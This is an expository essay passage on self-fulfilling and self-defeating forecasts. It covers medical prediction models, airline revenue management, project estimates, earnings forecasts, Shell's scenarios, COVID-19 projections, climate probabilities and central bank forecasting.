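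A model's AUC can fall because doctors used its predictions to prevent illness. Suppose a model classes 100 patients as high-risk and 100 as low-risk, and without treatment 30 of the high-risk patients and ten of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks from 30 to 15, the AUC drops from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, and 15 more people would have heart attacks.

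The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked this out for two groups of patients, assuming that doctors had previously treated everyone or no one and that the mix of patients stayed the same.

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
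| Those with a poor outlook | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a poor outlook | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals seldom fit these conditions exactly, because doctors already treat some patients and not others. The table is most useful as a warning against interpreting the AUC without knowing how treatment changed. The hospital could also compare survival before and after it introduced the model, but other changes in care might distort the comparison, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial. In 2024 they found that American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI focused on monitoring predictive performance.

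### Why good calibration can be a bad sign

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have revealed the problem that the AUC missed. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before doctors start to use it stays calibrated afterwards only if doctors treat the same patients as before or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

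Suppose the hospital had instead stopped treating the patients with slow-growing tumours. Radiotherapy did not affect their survival, so 60% of them would still live for six months, as would 40% of the treated group. The predictions would stay perfectly calibrated and the AUC would remain 0.60. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model like this is not useful for treatment decisions.

That goes too far, because the hospital would have spared 100 people the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival. The theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts, and only on average, so a treatment with no average effect in a group may still help some members and harm others.

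The standard response to poor calibration is to update the model with recent data, but here that would correct the predictions and leave the harmful policy in place. The new version would predict 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. The hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from the second group, 20% of them would survive, and the model would be well calibrated. A later reviewer who looked only at data from after the update would see a good AUC and excellent calibration, but no sign that patients had ever survived longer.

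### The spiral-down effect in airline booking

Airlines sell seats on the same flight at different fares. People who will pay the full fare often book late, so a revenue manager protects some seats for them by not selling them at a discount. Under Littlewood's rule, a standard method, the manager compares the discount fare with what the airline could expect to earn by keeping the seat. If the discount fare is half the full fare, a seat is worth keeping as long as the chance of selling it at full fare is at least 50%. The airline therefore protects about as many seats as the median forecast of full-fare demand.

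The airline has to estimate full-fare demand from past sales, which depend on how many seats it protected for full-fare passengers. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyse what happens when the manager ignores this dependence. Some travellers will pay full fare only if no discount ticket is available. When the airline offers more discount seats, these travellers buy them and full-fare sales fall. The manager takes this as a fall in full-fare demand, protects fewer seats on the next flight, and loses more full-fare sales.

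Suppose a plane has 100 seats, with a full fare of $400 and a discount fare of $200. On each flight, 90 people would pay full fare if there were no discount. Ten of them always buy full-fare tickets, perhaps because they need a refundable one, and the other 80 prefer a discount. Plenty of other people will fly only at the discount fare, and the 80 flexible travellers get four out of every five discount seats. The airline starts with a correct forecast of 90 full-fare customers, then uses the full-fare sales on each flight as its forecast for the next.

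| Flight | Full-fare forecast and seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 82 | $34,800 |
| 2 | 82 | 18 | 76 | $34,000 |
| 3 | 76 | 24 | 71 | $33,200 |

On the first flight, eight of the ten discount tickets go to people who would have paid full fare, so the airline sells 82 full-fare tickets instead of 90. On the second flight it releases 18 discount seats, and about 14 go to people who would have paid full fare. On the third, these travellers get about 19 of the 24 discount seats.

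If this continues, the forecast falls towards 50. At 50, the airline sells 50 discount tickets, 40 of them to flexible travellers, and has 50 full-fare customers left. This matches the forecast, so the forecast is a fixed point. Revenue is then $30,000 a flight, compared with $36,000 if the airline had offered no discount seats.

The accuracy figures improve throughout. The forecast is too high by eight tickets on the first flight, then by six and five, and eventually by none. The planes also get fuller, from 92 passengers to 100. Of these figures, only revenue gets worse, and the manager has an obvious explanation, since the forecasts seem to show that fewer people want full-fare tickets.

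The mistake is to treat full-fare demand as independent of what else is on sale. In a shorter 2004 version of the paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello stress that this demand isn't well defined in their model, because what customers buy depends on their options. Counting people who try to book after the plane is full doesn't solve the problem, because that count leaves out flexible travellers who have already bought discount tickets.

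The 2004 paper also shows how updating a forecast can do more harm than leaving it alone. In its example, a 100-seat plane attracts on average 50 people who want only discount tickets, then 50 flexible travellers, then 50 who will pay only full fare. The discount fare is 70% of the full fare, and the best policy is to protect 95 seats for full-fare sale. A manager who wrongly assumes that nobody is flexible, and expects 75 customers of each of the other types, would protect 70, which is a mistake but not a disaster. When Kleywegt and colleagues simulated a manager who kept adjusting the number of protected seats in response to sales, that number fell over many flights to the worst possible value.

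One reason is that full-fare sales are limited by the seats available. A week of weak demand can lower the forecast, but after a week of strong demand the records show only that the protected seats sold out. The warehouse's kettle forecast has the same problem, since a planner who sees all 20 kettles sell has no reason to forecast 200.

This evidence comes from mathematics and simulation, and does not show how much money any real airline lost. Kleywegt and colleagues note that some people in the industry already knew of the effect and that others had reproduced it in simulations in 2001. An airline can easily check the underlying assumption by looking at whether full-fare sales fall when it offers more discount seats. If they do, the airline needs a conditional forecast of full-fare sales for each number of protected seats.

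### Project estimates that become targets

People who work on a project usually know how long it is supposed to take and can often make the estimate come true. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) call this "work stretching" when people expand the work to fill a generous estimate and "work shrinking" when they cut it to fit a tight one. A project can finish on time because a programmer with two spare days improved the documentation, or because one who was two days behind skipped the testing.

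In *Impact of schedule estimation on software project behavior*, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick (1985) used a computer simulation to argue that a different estimate creates a different software project. This makes it hard to compare estimating methods using old records. Suppose a team expects a job to take 100 days and it takes 130. A new method that would have predicted 130 days looks perfect. But if the team had started with that estimate, it might have worked less urgently, added some features and taken 145 days. The new method would then have been 15 days out, and the software would have arrived 15 days later.

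Later studies suggest that the effect depends on how tight the estimate is. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe research by Nan and Harter on software teams whose clients had negotiated lower time estimates. Teams were more productive with a cut of up to 20% than with no cut, but larger cuts tended to reduce productivity. Since the clients chose how hard to push, some of this pattern may reflect differences between projects. In an experiment by Jørgensen and Sjøberg, programmers made more errors when the estimate was 40% below what their earlier work suggested.

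However, estimates do not always change the work. In *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019) asked 93 people how long they would need to judge 400 comparisons between two-digit numbers correctly. Before the first of three rounds, the researchers asked one group whether the task would take more or less than three minutes, and another whether it would take more or less than 20 minutes. They asked a third group neither question.

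The question had a large effect on the estimates. In the first round, people who had heard "three minutes" expected to take about six and a half minutes on average, and those who had heard "20 minutes" expected about fourteen and a half. The groups actually took about twelve and a half and thirteen minutes, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant in that round or the later ones.

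The conditions of the experiment help to explain this. Lorko and colleagues hid all the clocks and paid people more for working faster. They also paid for accurate estimates, but people who can't see the time would struggle to adjust their pace to match an estimate. An office worker with a calendar, a fixed salary and some choice about what counts as finished could more easily stretch the work to fit an estimate. Even then, managers may expect too much stretching. Chicago Booth Review's *This deadline related mistake may be costing you money* (2014) reports that employers who rely on intuition tend to overestimate how long workers will take to finish a well-defined task when the deadline is distant.

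Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a company that started paying project leaders a bonus for accurate estimates. Accuracy improved greatly the next year, but productivity fell. The project leaders had raised their estimates until they were almost sure not to exceed them, then spent the extra time on testing, training, documentation and quality. Some of that work was probably useful, but the company did not think it justified the cost and soon dropped the bonus.

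A manager who looked only at the gap between estimated and actual time would have thought the bonus a success. The manager would have had to compare the teams' output per day of work to see the problem. When estimates are very tight, the relevant measure is the number of faults found after delivery.

### Earnings forecasts

A company that publishes a forecast of its own profit can also make the forecast come true without changing the business, because calculating profit involves judgement. For example, accountants have to estimate how many customers will fail to pay their bills. Such adjustments, which move income or costs between periods without any cash changing hands, are called accruals.

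Suppose a company forecasts an annual profit of $100 million but is heading for $97 million. It had planned to set aside $8 million for unpaid bills. If it sets aside $5 million instead, it can report a profit of $100 million, and investors will see a forecast with no error. But if customers do leave $8 million unpaid, the $3 million it didn't set aside will reduce the next year's profit, and the company may need a larger adjustment to meet its next forecast.

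In 1999 the accounting researcher Kasznik hypothesized that managers would raise reported earnings that were about to fall short of their forecast and lower earnings that were about to exceed it, because they feared lawsuits and losing their reputation for accuracy. Kasznik expected the pressure to be stronger after a forecast that was too high, since disappointed investors are more likely to sue. The study found evidence that managers used accruals to raise earnings when they were in danger of missing their forecasts.

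Such evidence is indirect because nobody outside the company can see what it would have reported without the forecast. Researchers instead estimate what the company's accruals would normally be and treat any difference from that estimate as a sign of manipulation. But an unusual year can also cause a difference for innocent reasons.

A company can also reduce the error by changing the forecast. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal found in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World* that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, managers of American companies relied less on accruals that increased income and more on guidance, or giving outside analysts information that shapes their forecasts. If a company expects to earn $97 million, it can persuade analysts to lower their forecast from $100 million to $97 million. This can be honest and may give investors better information.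 The final error is zero whether the company changed its reported profit or the forecast, so the accuracy figures can't show which it did.

An investor can learn more by comparing reported profit with the cash that came in. If profits match the forecast every year while cash falls further behind profits, the forecasts are probably less impressive than they look. Analysts' forecasts from several months before the results are also a better test of foresight than those from the week before.

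### When people want a forecast to fulfil itself

Many predictions are useful because they fulfil themselves. A railway that publishes a departure time of 9:00 is predicting when the train will leave, and the driver, signallers and passengers all help make it true. Mayli M. cites the placebo effect as a medical example of an optimistic prediction that improves a patient's health.

Plans are often self-fulfilling. Suppose a builder announces that the walls of a house will be ready on 1 June. The electricians keep that week free, the supplier delivers the cable, and the plasterers turn down other work for the week after. Everyone now has a reason to keep to the date, including the builder, who would have to pay for any delay. An announcement of 8 June might have come true just as easily. It matters that people expect the same thing, as it does when depositors leave their money in a bank because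 they expect others to do the same.

This kind of coordination can be very valuable. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite estimates that the Great Pyramid of Giza may have needed as many as 15,000 builders and 45,000 people to support them. We know very little about how the Egyptians planned the work, but it is hard to see how so many people could have worked together without some shared idea of when each part would be finished.

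This works only if people can do what the plan requires. If the builder needs until 10 June to finish the walls, announcing 1 June won't make them ready sooner. The electricians will arrive to find unfinished walls, or the builder will meet the date by doing the job badly. After a few such announcements, the electricians will stop planning around the builder's dates.

The outcome must also be good for the people who have to live with it, including those who had no say in the forecast. If the date doesn't suit the electricians, they can object and the builder can change it. But Chris can't object to the prognosis, and the patients with fast-growing tumours may not know that the hospital would have treated them a year earlier. The airline's spiral doesn't meet this condition either. Some travellers get cheaper tickets, but the airline never intended to lower its fares and doesn't know it is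 doing so.

Even a plan that deserves to succeed is weak evidence of the planner's foresight. If a builder meets nine dates out of ten, a customer has good reason to trust the next one, because the record shows how well the builder organises work, which is what most customers want to know. The record is no reason to trust the builder's forecast of when the housing market will recover.

The findings on software teams suggest that a slightly ambitious target can also help people work faster. That is a reason to set the target, but not to give it to everyone as a forecast. If a builder hopes to finish a house in ten weeks but expects to need twelve, the crew can work towards ten, but the family moving in needs to be told twelve before they give notice on their flat.

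## How scenarios work and whether they leave events unchanged

The builder could tell the family that the house will take ten weeks with local bricks and fourteen with imported ones, instead of committing to twelve weeks. If the family pays extra for local bricks, they should be able to move in after ten weeks, and the fourteen-week estimate for imported bricks will be as accurate as it was before.

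People who publish scenario projections often stress that they are not predicting anything. The oil company Shell has used scenarios for more than 50 years. In a note in *The Digitalisation of Society*, Shell says that its scenarios "explore what could happen" and warns investors not to rely on them. Scenarios can still affect the future, as forecasts can, because a statement that stays true whatever people do may persuade them to do something.

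### Pierre Wack's method at Shell

In 1965 Shell adopted a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed, in effect, that the oil business would go on growing as before. Pierre Wack, an economist who led the company's research on its business environment from 1971 to 1981, came to distrust such forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) accepts that they are often reasonably accurate, but they depend on the world staying much the same. They fail when it changes, which is when a company most needs a warning.

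Wack's first scenarios, for Shell's French business, combined two uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep or relax the rules that limited Shell's market share. Each of the four resulting futures suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and managers had no better idea which to choose. In 1971 the planners produced four scenarios for the whole company, and top managers couldn't use those either.

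Wack's remedy was to separate the uncertainties from what he calls predetermined elements. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can expect trouble downstream at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

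Shell's planners looked for something similar in the oil market. They studied each producing country's reserves and how much oil revenue it could usefully spend. The oil companies' reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But its government would then earn more than it could spend, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would do better to seek higher prices than to raise production. The planners concluded that a disruption was coming, but they did not know when it would start, how far prices would rise or how governments would respond.

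In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil ran short in 1975, and either private companies solved the problem, governments did, or nobody did. In the B family, the world had enough oil. The B scenarios showed managers how much they had to assume to carry on as usual. One, which the planners called "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers, and no war or accident that needed spare supplies. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. Even with only three regions and independent chances, the probability that all three would yield enough was less than 3%.

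The scenarios impressed senior managers, but over the next few months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack then aimed to change how managers saw the world, rather than to write a good document. In the 1973 scenarios, prepared before the Arab oil embargo began that October, the planners made the disruption the standard case. They kept two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early.

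By 1973, Shell's scenarios included an unconditional forecast that oil prices would rise sharply in the 1970s, although the 1972 scenarios had put the disruption about two years too late. Much of the scenarios' value came from that forecast, so their success is weak evidence for planning without predictions. The usual account of the success also comes largely from Wack, who had run the project. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, notes the "considerable hyperbole" in the management literature that followed his articles.

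### Two-by-two designs in epidemic modelling

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub used the two-by-two layout that had disappointed Wack in France, but often put a decision on one axis. Runge and colleagues distinguish interventions, which a decision-maker at least partly controls, from uncertainties, which no decision-maker controls. In September 2021, for example, the Hub's ninth round compared vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 with not vaccinating them, each with and without a new variant of the virus. Its designers had in mind the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

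This design shows whether the best decision depends on the unknown. Suppose an agency is choosing who should get a booster, and modellers project the following hospital admissions (the figures are invented):

| Who gets a booster | No new variant | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Over-65s only | 300,000 | 700,000 |
| All adults | 240,000 | 560,000 |

The wider programme prevents 60,000 admissions without a new variant and 140,000 with one. If the agency thinks the programme is worth the money whenever it prevents at least 50,000 admissions, it can go ahead without knowing whether the variant will appear. If the programme is so expensive that it needs to prevent 100,000, the right decision depends on whether the variant appears.

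Only six of the Hub's first 17 rounds crossed an intervention with an unknown in this way. Another three compared interventions, and the other eight combined only unknowns. The preferred intervention did not change with the unknown in any of the six rounds that crossed the two. Runge and colleagues call this a relief for decision-makers but wonder whether the designers had picked the unknowns that mattered most.

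Whether a factor is a decision or an uncertainty depends on the reader. A CDC recommendation on vaccines is a decision for the CDC but an uncertainty for a hospital planning its staffing. It can also change over time. Runge and colleagues treat vaccination and social distancing as decisions in the early rounds and as uncertainties in the fifth, in May 2021, because by then health agencies seemed resigned to whatever people chose to do.

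### Why action does not refute a scenario projection

The planner's original 70% forecast combined a 90% chance of running out if the drivers went on strike with a 40% chance if they didn't. Suppose the manager reads these figures and offers the supplier a better price, which pays for a wage rise and cuts the chance of a strike from 60% to 10%. The forecast is now

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

The manager has made one condition less likely, so the 70% figure is out of date. Both projections still hold, because the manager hasn't changed what would happen under either condition.

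As with conditional forecasts, this requires that readers' actions affect the outcome only through the stated conditions. Epidemic scenarios often don't meet this requirement, because people who read what would happen "without government restrictions" may stay at home anyway.

A bad projection, like a good one, is hard to test if its conditions never occur. A planner could alarm the manager with a careless strike scenario every month, and nobody would discover the errors as long as the manager always prevented the strike. Reviewers can test projections whose conditions came close to reality, as they did for some of the Hub's, but they usually can't do this for a scenario that succeeds as a warning.

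### The Imperial College projections of March 2020

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published the best-known scenario projections of the pandemic. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything. Their model simulated people mixing in homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community. It assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, which led to 81% of the population catching the virus. About 0.9% of infected people would die. For a population of 65 million, this gives

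65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

which is close to the published figure for Great Britain.

Ferguson and colleagues described this scenario as unlikely. They also projected that deaths would halve if people with symptoms isolated, their households quarantined and the over-70s kept their distance from others. Even then, at the peak, eight times as many patients would need intensive care as there were beds. The alternative was suppression, which meant cutting transmission until each infected person infected fewer than one other on average. It required social distancing by the whole population, at least on and off, until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later. Ferguson and colleagues explicitly favoured suppression, calling it the "preferred policy option" for countries that could achieve it.

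The next day, Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020) credited the projections with quickly changing strategy in both countries. The NZ Herald called them "forecasts" and reported that Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, had cited them at a news conference. The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

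The UK's first restrictions came on the day of publication, so public reaction to the projections can't explain them. But officials had seen the team's work earlier. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), dated 2 March, estimated the effects of various combinations of measures. Ministers could also see the overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary of its findings, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, describes the advice to lock down as "clear and compelling". The projections were almost certainly one reason for the lockdown, but it might well have happened without them, perhaps later.

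The Inquiry cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that this figure also came from Ferguson's team, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. The figure is itself a scenario projection, and no future event can settle the argument because the earlier lockdown it assumes can no longer happen.

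The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed no control measures and no changes in people's behaviour, a condition overlooked by those who call it a failed forecast. But if the projections brought the lockdown forward by even a few days, they also changed the course of the epidemic.

### South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios

In 1991 and 1992, while South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch to write scenarios for the next ten years. Adam Kahane, who worked on scenarios for Shell, led the discussions. The group settled on four stories:

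- In "Ostrich", the white government avoids a genuine settlement.
- In "Lame Duck", a settlement produces a weak government that can't make decisions.
- In "Icarus", a popular new government spends far more than the country can afford, and the economy crashes.
- In "Flight of the Flamingos", the country makes slow, steady progress in which everyone shares.

The group gave no probabilities, but it made clear which future it preferred. It publicised the stories through a newspaper insert, a video and dozens of presentations to political parties and other organisations. "Icarus" was a warning to the African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win power and had promised to reduce poverty quickly. Two of the ANC's economists, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, had helped to write it. Manuel became finance minister in 1996 and Mboweni later ran the central bank, and both became known for cautious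 economic policies. By Kahane's account, Mboweni assured people when he took over the bank that South Africa was not Icarus.

Shell (2013), a company history, includes a case study of how scenarios "inspired new visions for post-apartheid South Africa". The people involved clearly remembered the stories and used them in argument, but it is much harder to show that the stories changed policy. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, the new government inherited large debts, and foreign investors were watching it closely. Any of these could have made the ANC cautious, and Manuel and Mboweni may have joined the project because they already had doubts about heavy spending. The scenarios probably helped to spread an idea that had other strong support.

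### When scenarios have little effect

Scenarios often leave events unchanged. The strategy team's four markets are ten years away and call for different responses, so one reader might prepare for the new competitor while another prepares for customers who buy directly from the factory. The business magazine strategy+business notes that most companies struggle to make effective decisions based on their scenarios.

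Shell's planners also briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming disruption. They concluded that these governments would react only after it had happened. *Ghost in a Shell* describes the scenarios as "performative devices", meant to convince governments, the public and Shell's own managers that the world still needed large oil companies. Planners later used scenarios to look for ways to calm opposition to industrial projects by involving local people in the planning. These attempts to influence events did not necessarily succeed. The embargo went ahead because the governments that imposed it were not the ones Shell was trying to persuade. If the scenarios made a difference in 1973, they affected how well Shell coped.

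A scenario can change events even when its horizon is long. A long horizon weakens the pressure to act today, but it also leaves time for slow responses, such as closing a refinery or building a railway. The strategy team's document could lead the company to reject a fifteen-year lease, and by the tenth year that decision would matter more than any rush order. Its effect would also be hard to trace, because by then few people would remember why the company rejected the lease.

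### Experiments on demand forecasts and production orders

Scenarios can also affect what a company does next week. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast demand for six phones and tablets and decide how many of each to produce. Everyone saw 20 weeks of past demand. One group of 23 saw nothing else. Another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the remaining 22 read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier.

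The researchers had generated the demand figures as random variation around 125 units a week, so the best forecast was always 125. Students' forecasts were wrong by an average of 17 units without scenarios, 24 with mild scenarios and 23 with strong ones. A commercial forecasting program was wrong by 11.

Seeing two opposite futures did not make the students less sure of themselves. In all three groups, their stated confidence implied that demand had a standard deviation of about five or six units. The true standard deviation was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the rest.

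The students then had to divide 750 units of production capacity among the six products. Making 125 of each would have given the highest expected sales, about 696 units. Students without scenarios placed orders that would have led to average sales of 665 units, compared with 628 for students with mild scenarios and 643 for those with strong scenarios. The scenarios did not affect how many phones customers wanted, but they reduced the company's expected sales.

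People often read too much into the latest figure, and the scenarios made this worse. For the products with steadier demand, students without scenarios moved their forecast by about 1.1 units for every unit by which the latest week differed from the average, while students with scenarios moved it by about 1.5. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students believed the optimistic scenario and dismissed the pessimistic one after a good week, and did the reverse after a bad week. When the researchers recalculated the orders using the program's forecasts instead of the students', the groups no longer differed significantly. The students still rated the scenarios' usefulness above four out of five.

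The test put scenarios at a disadvantage because the ones it used contained no useful information. Demand was random, so the supplier dispute was irrelevant, whereas in a real company it might be the most important fact available. The experiment is better evidence that people misuse pairs of opposing scenarios than that companies should stop writing them.

Related experiments had similar results. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*) asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen an opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013, *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*) gave participants past data and a model's forecasts, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither.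 The scenarios made people more confident in the ranges they forecast. In some other studies, people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident.

### The dispute over probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for the world's greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The following year it used these scenarios and a range of climate models to project that the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C by 2100.

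The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that governments needed to know whether warming of 5.8°C was a serious possibility or a remote one, and that if the experts wouldn't tell them, people who knew less would guess. He also pointed out that the answer depends heavily on how people guess. If every temperature in the IPCC's range is equally likely, the chance of more than 4.5°C is 30%. But the extremes require both unusual emissions and an unusually sensitive or insensitive climate, while middling temperatures can come about in many ways. If the probability instead rises steadily to a peak in the middle of the range and then falls, the chance is 17%.

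Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a natural event from repeated measurements, but the world's economy will follow only one path, which depends on choices people have yet to make. In their view, any probabilities would be personal opinions, and publishing them would make the future look better understood than it is. Schneider again argued in *Climatic Change* in 2002 that experts should give subjective probabilities and explain their confidence in them.

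Such probabilities are subjective, as Grübler and Nakicenovic said, but so is the 60% chance of a drivers' strike, and the manager is still better off having it. A more serious difficulty is that governments read the scenarios and also help determine emissions. The IPCC would have to forecast how its own readers would respond in order to give the probability of high emissions, as Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme pointed out in 2004.

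Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper had already avoided much of this difficulty in a 2001 paper in *Science*. They assumed that governments would adopt no policies to limit climate change, treated the scenarios as equally likely, and found a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. The equal weighting is open to question, but the general approach is sensible. Forecasters can treat their readers' choices as conditions and give probabilities for everything else.

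The booster example shows when those probabilities are needed. If the wider programme has to prevent only 50,000 admissions, the agency can ignore the chance of a new variant. If it has to prevent 100,000, the agency should go ahead only when that chance is above 50%, because 60,000 + 0.5 × 80,000 = 100,000. An agency that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide, and its decision will imply an estimate.

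Later experience supports Schneider's warning that readers would guess. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that many people were treating a scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible.

### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

The Bank of England moved in the opposite direction from the one Schneider wanted. Since the 1990s it had published fan charts, which use shaded bands to show the probability of different inflation rates. After the Bank badly underestimated the rise in inflation, which peaked at 11.1% in 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 Bernanke recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts, from which he thought readers learned little, and publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast.

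The central forecast was already hard to interpret. It assumes that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect, even if the committee that sets them disagrees. If the Bank forecasts inflation of 1.5% on that assumption, below its 2% target, traders can infer that rates will probably be lower than they had expected. Their trades then change the path that markets expect, so the forecast's assumption is out of date.

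A scenario can make the Bank's thinking clearer. In May 2025, for example, the Bank published one scenario in which uncertainty weakened spending and another in which inflation proved more persistent. Scenarios like these help borrowers and employers work out how the Bank might respond, and adjust before it acts. This influence is a large part of why a central bank publishes scenarios, since it controls inflation partly through what people expect.

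Going into 2026, the Bank was still publishing its central projection, with scenarios alongside it. The scenarios suit readers who want to know how the Bank would react to a change in the economy. But a family deciding whether to fix its mortgage rate also needs to know how likely that change is, which it can't learn from a scenario with no probability attached.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years. It has two endings. In one, companies and governments race ahead and lose control of AI, and in the other they slow down. In the introduction, the writers call the scenario a "best guess" and say they hope to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". They therefore meant it both to be accurate and to help readers avoid the worse ending.

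Many people took the title as a forecast that AI would reach this level in 2027. The writers later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They had therefore thought it more likely than not that AI would take longer than the story suggested. A probability beside the date would have made that clear.

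## Judging a forecast after someone has acted on it

Even a forecast with a clear date and probability is hard to check once someone has acted on it. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, and an engineer correctly forecasts that each has a 30% chance of failing this month. Mechanics have time to repair half of them, and a repair cuts a machine's chance of failing to 5%. About 150 of the unrepaired machines and 25 of the repaired ones then fail:

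500 × 0.30 + 500 × 0.05 = 175

The failure rate is 17.5%, so the forecast of 30% looks far too high. A forecast of 17.5% for every machine would have had a better Brier score, 0.144 against 0.160.

That lower forecast could have been expensive. Suppose a repair costs $1,000 and a failure costs $5,000. At a 30% risk, a repair prevents an average loss of $1,250, so it is worth making. A manager who thought the risk without a repair was 17.5% would expect a repair to save only $625 and would repair none of the machines, and about 300 would fail.

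If the mechanics chose which machines to repair by drawing lots, the engineer can check the forecast against the unrepaired half, where 30% failed. But mechanics rarely choose that way. Suppose half the machines make a grinding noise that the engineer doesn't know about. The noisy ones have a 50% chance of failing and the quiet ones 10%, so 30% is still correct on average. The mechanics repair 400 noisy machines and 100 quiet ones. About 50 of the 100 unrepaired noisy machines then fail, as do about 40 of the 400 unrepaired quiet ones. That is only 18% of the unrepaired machines, so the forecast again looks too high.

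The engineer can correct for this if the mechanics wrote down which machines were noisy. Half of the unrepaired noisy machines failed, as did a tenth of the unrepaired quiet ones. The factory has equal numbers of noisy and quiet machines, so the average risk without repairs was 30%. This correction works only if the notes cover everything that affected both the mechanics' decisions and the risk of failure. The engineer also can't make it if the mechanics repaired every noisy machine, because then nobody knows how often noisy machines fail when left alone.

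Repairs can also affect unrepaired machines. If operators move work to the repaired machines, the others run for fewer hours and fail less often.

### The thermostat problem

The repairs hid part of the risk, but a perfectly judged response would hide all of it. A good thermostat keeps a house at 20°C by making the furnace burn more fuel on cold days. Someone with only the records would find no relationship between the indoor temperature and either the weather or fuel use, and might conclude that the furnace does nothing.

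The economist Milton Friedman's *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) praised the US Federal Reserve by comparing inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and later inflation to that of a room with a fairly good one. Other economists have since used the same idea as a warning about statistics. A blog post quoted by Washington Monthly describes a driver who presses the accelerator on hills. If the driver judges every hill correctly, the car's speed has no correlation with the pedal or the slope, and any changes in speed come from things the driver couldn't see.

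Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, applied the same reasoning to the signals that central banks watch. Researchers had been testing whether commodity prices, for example, helped to predict inflation, and took a weak result as a reason to ignore them. In Woodford's simplified model,

inflation = indicator + policy + chance

where each term is the number of percentage points it adds to inflation. If the indicator is at 2, the bank can set policy to −2. A bank that always does this leaves only chance, and a researcher who later tests the indicator will find that it predicts nothing. If the bank offsets only half of each signal, the researcher will find that a one-point rise in the indicator goes with half a point of extra inflation. The test measures how much of the warning the bank failed to act on, which says little about how good the warning was.

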